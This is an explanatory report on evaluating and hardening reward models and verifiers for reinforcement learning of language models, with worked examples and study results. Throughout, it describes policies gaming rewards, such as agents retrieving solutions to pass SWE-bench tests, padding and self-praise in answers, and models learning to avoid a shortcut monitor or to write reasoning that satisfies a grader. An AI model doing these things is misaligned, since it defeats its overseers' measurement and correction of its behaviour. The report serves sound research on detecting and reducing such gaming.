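If a high score on a public benchmark reliably predicted how well a reward model works in use, a developer could choose the top-scoring model and skip most of these steps. Malik and colleagues tested whether it does, using RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased and from real users. On most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

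Reward models' RewardBench 2 scores predicted their best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from the same policy on seven other benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. The average scores of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

The RewardBench 2 paper then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. A model trained directly on the same preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised the policy's average to about the same level. RewardBench 2 scores could therefore be used to identify bad reward models, but not to rank the decent ones.

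Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse in training. These had started from a different model than the policy had, or their training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own setup rather than simply download the model. These results come from one policy. They also cover only the best checkpoint from each run, so they don't show which reward models would have led to a collapse later.

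The original RewardBench was an even worse guide to results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on it correlated with worse results. Malik and colleagues see signs that developers had tuned their reward models to the benchmark, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

Razin and colleagues give a theoretical reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward ranks outputs, but the speed of learning also depends on how far apart it scores the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. They measure this with the reward variance:

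$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E_{y,y'\sim\pi}\left[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\right]$$

Consider two rewards for the contract summaries:

| Summary | Goal score | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Excellent | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Reward A ranks all three pairs correctly, and Reward B gets one wrong. Suppose the policy writes bad summaries half the time, good ones half the time, and excellent ones almost never. The reward variance is about 0.000025 under A and 0.25 under B. With ordinary policy-gradient training, the policy initially improves about 100 times faster under B. For a stronger policy that writes only good and excellent summaries, A is much better, because B would train it to write fewer excellent ones. Because the best reward depends on the policy, no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

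Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time 10 times longer. They also prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that misranks almost every pair of outputs. That proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable probability for each output, but their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters also support the theory. In some cases, training on a proxy with a higher variance gave better results than training on the ground-truth reward.

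GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes a gap of 0.01 count as much as a gap of 1. In principle this should reduce the problem, but if a judge's scores for the same summary vary by more than 0.01, GRPO mostly amplifies noise. The developer can use the labels from step 2 to check for this, by comparing how much scores vary within each group to how much they vary when the judge scores one summary several times.

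### Two pass marks for one task

Suppose 60% of the policy's contract summaries are good, and the developer is choosing between two judges that give only a pass or a fail. The judges' error rates are known from large samples, and each judge's errors are independent across summaries.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad summaries accepted | 1% | 15% |
| Good summaries rejected | 50% | 5% |
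| Accepted summaries that are good | 98.7% | 90.5% |
| Summaries drawn for each one accepted | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| One good and one bad summary: right order | 49.5% | 80.8% |
| One good and one bad summary: tied | 50.0% | 18.5% |
| One good and one bad summary: wrong order | 0.5% | 0.8% |

For acceptance, the developer might require at least 95% of accepted summaries to be good. Only the strict judge meets this requirement. It rejects half of the good summaries, but this requires only a few extra draws. At that rejection rate, it would meet the requirement as long as it accepted less than 3.9% of bad summaries. To establish that with 95% confidence, the developer would need to test the judge on 120 bad summaries and find that it accepts no more than one, which means labelling about 300 summaries in total. The requirement also has to hold on the hardest contracts. On contracts where only 10% of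 summaries are good, only 85% of the summaries the strict judge accepts would be good, so the developer would need a stricter judge or human review for them.

For a reward, the developer might require the judge to score a good summary above a bad one of the same contract at least 70% of the time. The lenient judge passes, but the strict one fails because it gives both summaries the same score in half of these pairs. These ties matter most on hard contracts. Where only 10% of summaries are good, the strict judge would reject all sixteen summaries in 38% of GRPO groups, compared with 1.5% for the lenient judge. The policy would learn nothing from those groups.

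The 70% mark is a judgement call and isn't enough on its own, so the developer also needs to read the bad summaries that the lenient judge accepted. If most of them invent a clause in confident legal language, the policy can learn to do that for every contract, which makes the judge unsuitable as a reward despite its better ranking. If their faults vary between contracts, the judge is ready for the best-of-n test and then the pilot.

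## What reduces gaming once training has begun?

A verifier that passed every test before training can still fail late in a long run. The developer can then change the rubric, penalise the shortcuts, return to an earlier checkpoint or hold the policy closer to where it started.

### Scoring answers on part of the rubric

Under a fixed rubric, if a bulleted summary at the top of an answer earns the points for good organisation, it earns them at every training step and on every prompt with a similar criterion. *Rubric Dropout*, which Scale AI and several universities published in August 2026, leaves a random share of the criteria out of the reward, usually about 30% or 50%, and makes a new selection at every step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same subset of criteria, because GRPO compares their scores. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so dropout requires no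 extra judging.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and dropout removes each of them with a probability of 50%. Answer A uses a trick to score a full point above the group's average on one criterion and is average on the rest. Answer B is a full point above average on six criteria. A loses its whole lead half the time, while B loses its whole lead only 1.6% of the time ($0.5^6$). In general, if an answer is $\delta_k$ above the group's average on criterion $k$, which has weight $w_k$, and dropout removes a share $f$ of the criteria, the answer's lead $u$ has

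$$E[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

A's lead averages 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, and B's averages 3 points with a standard deviation of 1.2. The trick's reward is therefore much noisier, which should make the trick slower to learn. But dropout only halves both average leads, so the trick still raises the average reward. The team presents this argument only as an intuition and does not account for GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

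To test the method, the team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the policy's answers to separate test prompts using the full rubrics. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model. The gap is how many points higher GPT-4o mini scored the same answers late in training.

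| Domain and dropout | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medicine, about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell by 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Truncation may explain some of the fall without dropout, since every late answer in that run reached the length limit and many were probably cut off. Dropping more criteria didn't help. In medicine, dropping 60% gave an average of 27.7, slightly worse than dropping none.

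The team ran nearly every configuration only once. The exception, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, shows how much results can vary by chance. Its first run averaged 26.2 and its second 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the run without dropout. The paper's largest reported gain in medicine, three points, comes from that first run. The science result for the largest model is more convincing because the gain was more than twice as large and 30% dropout scored almost the same as 50%.

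Rubrics often contain redundant criteria, which weakens dropout. In one medical rubric about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury, four of the 16 criteria require the same anatomical reason in different words. Dropping eight criteria at random removes all four only about 4% of the time. The team therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit. This version scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons. However, the 2.8-point gain is measured against the weaker of the two medical runs above. Averaged over both runs of each version, that gain is about 0.9 points.

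### Writing new criteria as the policy changes

Dropout can't discourage a fault that no criterion mentions. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training. Before each update, a model compares eight pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a control, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. The comparing model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After it removes duplicates, about eight new criteria remain and count towards the reward for that update.

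One prompt in the paper asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and its rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full score as one that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers can produce a criterion that separates them. One criterion generated by the method during training was against "over-specification and over-enumeration", the kind of padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found in their medical answers.

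Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Let $g_{\text{full}}$ be the average update that a complete rubric would produce and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the update from the actual one. Then

$$\lVert g_{\text{full}} - g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert \le \sqrt{E\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\sum_{\text{missing}}|w_k|$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. The more weight the missing criteria would have had, the further training can go astray. The bound assumes that the judge marks every criterion correctly and that the new criteria belong in the complete rubric. A model that misreads a difference between two answers can add a criterion that makes the reward worse.

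The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts with rubrics written by people. The table shows win rates on two chat benchmarks.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Fixed rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Criteria added from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Criteria added from comparisons with the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
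| Criteria added from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

With fixed rubrics, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 16.4 points, but the length-adjusted rate fell slightly, which suggests that the policy had mostly learned to write longer answers. Adding criteria from comparisons raised the length-adjusted rate by 2.2 to 3.3 points over the untrained model, much less than the unadjusted gain. In a separate run on expert science prompts, the best version scored 38.1% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 36.2% for fixed rubrics, a difference of about four of the benchmark's 198 questions.

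None of these tests measures gaming directly. If the method worked mainly by catching habits that grow during training, the starting model should be the better control, because the previous step's policy already has most of those habits. The two controls gave similar results, so some of the benefit may come from having more criteria for each prompt. *DR Tulu* (2025) also uses rubrics that change during training, for models that search the web and write answers with citations.

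Adding criteria makes the training reward harder to interpret, because a score of 0.8 at step 300 may be based on different criteria than a score of 0.8 at step 100. Rezaei and colleagues therefore measured progress on separate prompts with fixed human rubrics.

### Penalising how an agent got its result

A test suite checks only the finished code, so an agent can pass by copying a fix from the internet instead of working it out. Before training, the Qwen team removed later commits from each project's history and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. In 4.32% of the runs the team reviewed, the agent still retrieved material from the solution. Those runs passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all runs.

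*The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that checks the record of each run, including its commands, network requests and edited files. It looks for patterns on a list, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that shows the merged fix. For each pattern, the list gives the evidence to look for, what the agent could learn by acting that way, and how to respond. When a run matches a high-risk pattern during training, a penalty reduces the reward for the shortcut.

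The list changes as the policy learns. After each stretch of training, the team samples new runs, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent searches them for new shortcuts, and those that recur go on the list for the next stretch. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
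| Passed without a monitored shortcut ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a monitored shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the overall pass rate would have chosen the wrong model. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained without the monitor passed more tasks with a monitored shortcut (41.35%) than without one (36.49%).

These rates count only the shortcuts that the monitor recognises, so a pass that used any other shortcut would count as clean. The same monitor also supplied the penalty, so the fall to 0.56% shows that the policy stopped doing what the monitor penalises, but doesn't by itself show that it stopped taking shortcuts.

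The 20-point rise in clean passes also doesn't show how much better the model became at programming. The team counted an attempt as a failure whenever the unmonitored model took a shortcut, although the model might have solved some of those tasks without one. Its pass rate without shortcuts could be anywhere from 40.22% to 68.79%, and the monitored model's 60.53% lies inside that range. A fairer comparison would run both models in an environment where the known shortcuts don't work. The main results also don't include how often the monitor penalised legitimate research, such as reading a library's documentation on GitHub.

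### Finding a habit in the training log

Listing patterns is harder when the output is prose, because a habit may look suspicious only once it has become common. The detector that Wang and colleagues tested on their CHERRL runs compares answers from early and late in training to find such habits.

The detector found the gaming in all six runs. Its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps, partly because some habits had no sharp beginning. The researchers also varied their definition of when gaming had begun, which gave a range of possible starting points for each run. The detector's estimates fell outside those ranges by a total of only 11 steps. Checking each run cost the researchers about five cents.

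The detector was less reliable at describing the habit. In a HealthBench run, one version located the start of the self-praise to within one step but labelled it a formatting template. A developer who acted on that label would have penalised formatting instead of self-praise.

The detector also worked from the logs of completed runs, after the habits had become common. When the researchers allowed it only a few searches, it often placed the start of a habit near the end of the run, where the habit was obvious. No one has yet tested whether it could raise an alarm early in a live run. For now, it is most useful for helping a developer decide which checkpoint to return to before changing the reward and resuming training. Wang and colleagues leave that repair to future work.

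### Stopping earlier and staying closer

The simplest remedy is to stop training when a reference measure peaks. In *Rubric Dropout*'s medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at around step 240, while the score from the training judge, GPT-4o mini, kept rising until step 600 for the same answers. Choosing a checkpoint by the training judge's score would have selected one from long after the policy had started to get worse.

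Stopping at the right time mattered more than dropout in these runs. At its best, the science model without dropout scored 67.5, about ten points above the dropout model's late-training average. The best scores with and without dropout differed by only 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 in science. Dropout therefore mainly protects against stopping too late, which helps when a developer can't run frequent reference checks. The need for this protection varies widely. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lowered the panel's score by less than 2%.

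A peak becomes visible only after the score has fallen, so the developer has to save checkpoints, train past the apparent peak and then go back to an earlier checkpoint. The highest of 30 noisy scores is partly luck, so the chosen checkpoint needs another test on new prompts. For the contract summaries, a stronger judge could score every saved checkpoint, and the lawyers could compare the few nearest the peak. If the rubric is sound, the self-internalization gap is a warning sign that takes fewer resources to measure. If the policy trains on several kinds of task, its scores on them may peak at different times, and then no single checkpoint would be best for all of them.

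A drift penalty limits how far the policy can move from the starting model. With the penalty from the RLVR formula, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose an exploit makes up 1% of the starting model's outputs and earns a reward of 1.0, while everything else earns 0.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exploit's share rises to 36%. With $\beta = 0.4$, it rises only to 2.7%. But the penalty depends only on probabilities, so if that 1% consisted of excellent answers instead of exploits, their share would also stop at 2.7%.

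Gao and colleagues found that the penalty didn't improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from the starting model. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, so it may have little benefit over stopping training early. A developer still needs a reference measure to decide how strong the penalty should be.

### Should a good check go into the reward?

If a developer has a second check that catches gaming, adding it to the reward instead of using it only for monitoring can help a great deal, as the Qwen team's monitor did. Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one also reduced gaming in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. One obstacle is cost, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini.

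The other obstacle is that a check loses much of its value as evidence once it affects the reward. Suppose that 30% of an agent's passes use shortcuts that a monitor recognises and 2% use shortcuts that it doesn't. Training with a penalty for the recognised shortcuts cuts them to 1% of passes. The monitor would then flag 1% of passes whether the unrecognised shortcuts had stayed at 2% or risen to 15%. Its readings are no longer a reasonable guide to how much the agent is gaming, because they now mostly reflect how well the agent avoids the monitor.

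The same concern applies to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If a grader rewards or penalises this reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well while behaving as before, which makes the reasoning less useful for finding out what the model is doing. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the automated graders in its reinforcement learning do not see the chain of thought.

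A developer can get some of both benefits by keeping at least two checks. For the contract summaries, the developer could put a test for invented clauses into the reward and keep the lawyers' grades out of it. If the lawyers find a new fault, the developer can add a criterion for that fault to the reward without training on the grades themselves. The lawyers then need to grade new summaries, because their old grades helped shape the reward.

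Even this puts some optimisation pressure on the reference measure. Choosing among 30 checkpoints by the lawyers' grades applies much less pressure than thousands of training updates. But a developer who keeps redesigning the reward until the grades improve is also selecting for high grades, so setting aside one batch of labels for a final test is worthwhile.

### Does every fixed reward stop working?

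*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as policies become more capable, and that developers must keep improving the verifier alongside the policy. According to the Qwen team, a reward can stop working because the policy learns to exploit the reward's errors, or because nearly every output earns full marks and leaves the policy little to learn from.

In the studies above, the Qwen agent's clean passes fell sharply late in training when there was no monitor. In the medical run without dropout, the policy earned 98% of the available reward on its training prompts while the stronger judge's score for its test answers was falling. Both results are good reasons not to train indefinitely against one rubric or test suite.

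But these runs show the effect of training the same policy for longer, whereas the team's claim is about policies becoming more capable. The evidence on capability is mixed. Rajan's stronger attacker found many more ways past the same tests than the weaker one. In *Rubric Dropout*'s medical runs without dropout, though, the gap between the two judges was smaller for the largest policy (40.3 points) than for the smallest (50.0), and the larger policies' scores didn't consistently fall further from their peaks. Those policies are all small, so we can infer little from them about the agents the Qwen team has in mind.

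The claim also doesn't apply to every reward. A correct proof checker stays correct as the policy improves, although the developer may need harder theorems to keep the policy learning. Zhang's weak test suites remained usable throughout training because their errors didn't spread from task to task. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues doesn't show that every proxy will fail, though the Qwen team cites it in calling reward hacking inevitable.

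There is less evidence for the second part of the claim, that verifiers must keep changing during training. Rezaei and colleagues' changing rubrics did better than fixed ones but also contained more criteria. RLAC provides more direct evidence, because its biographies contained more correct claims when Wu and colleagues kept training the critic than when they froze it. The Qwen team compared its monitor with no monitor, but not with one whose list stayed the same. It left training the evaluator and the policy together to future work.

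The team could test the claim by training three copies of the same agent: one with the monitor's first list, one with a list that changes during training, and one with the finished list from the start. Reviewers who hadn't seen any of the lists would look for shortcuts. If the copies with the changing list and the finished list did equally well, developers would mainly need a more complete list, and could try to write one before training, as RubricArmor does for rubrics. If the copy with the finished list found new shortcuts that the changing list would have caught, that would be much stronger evidence that the verifier has to change along with the policy.
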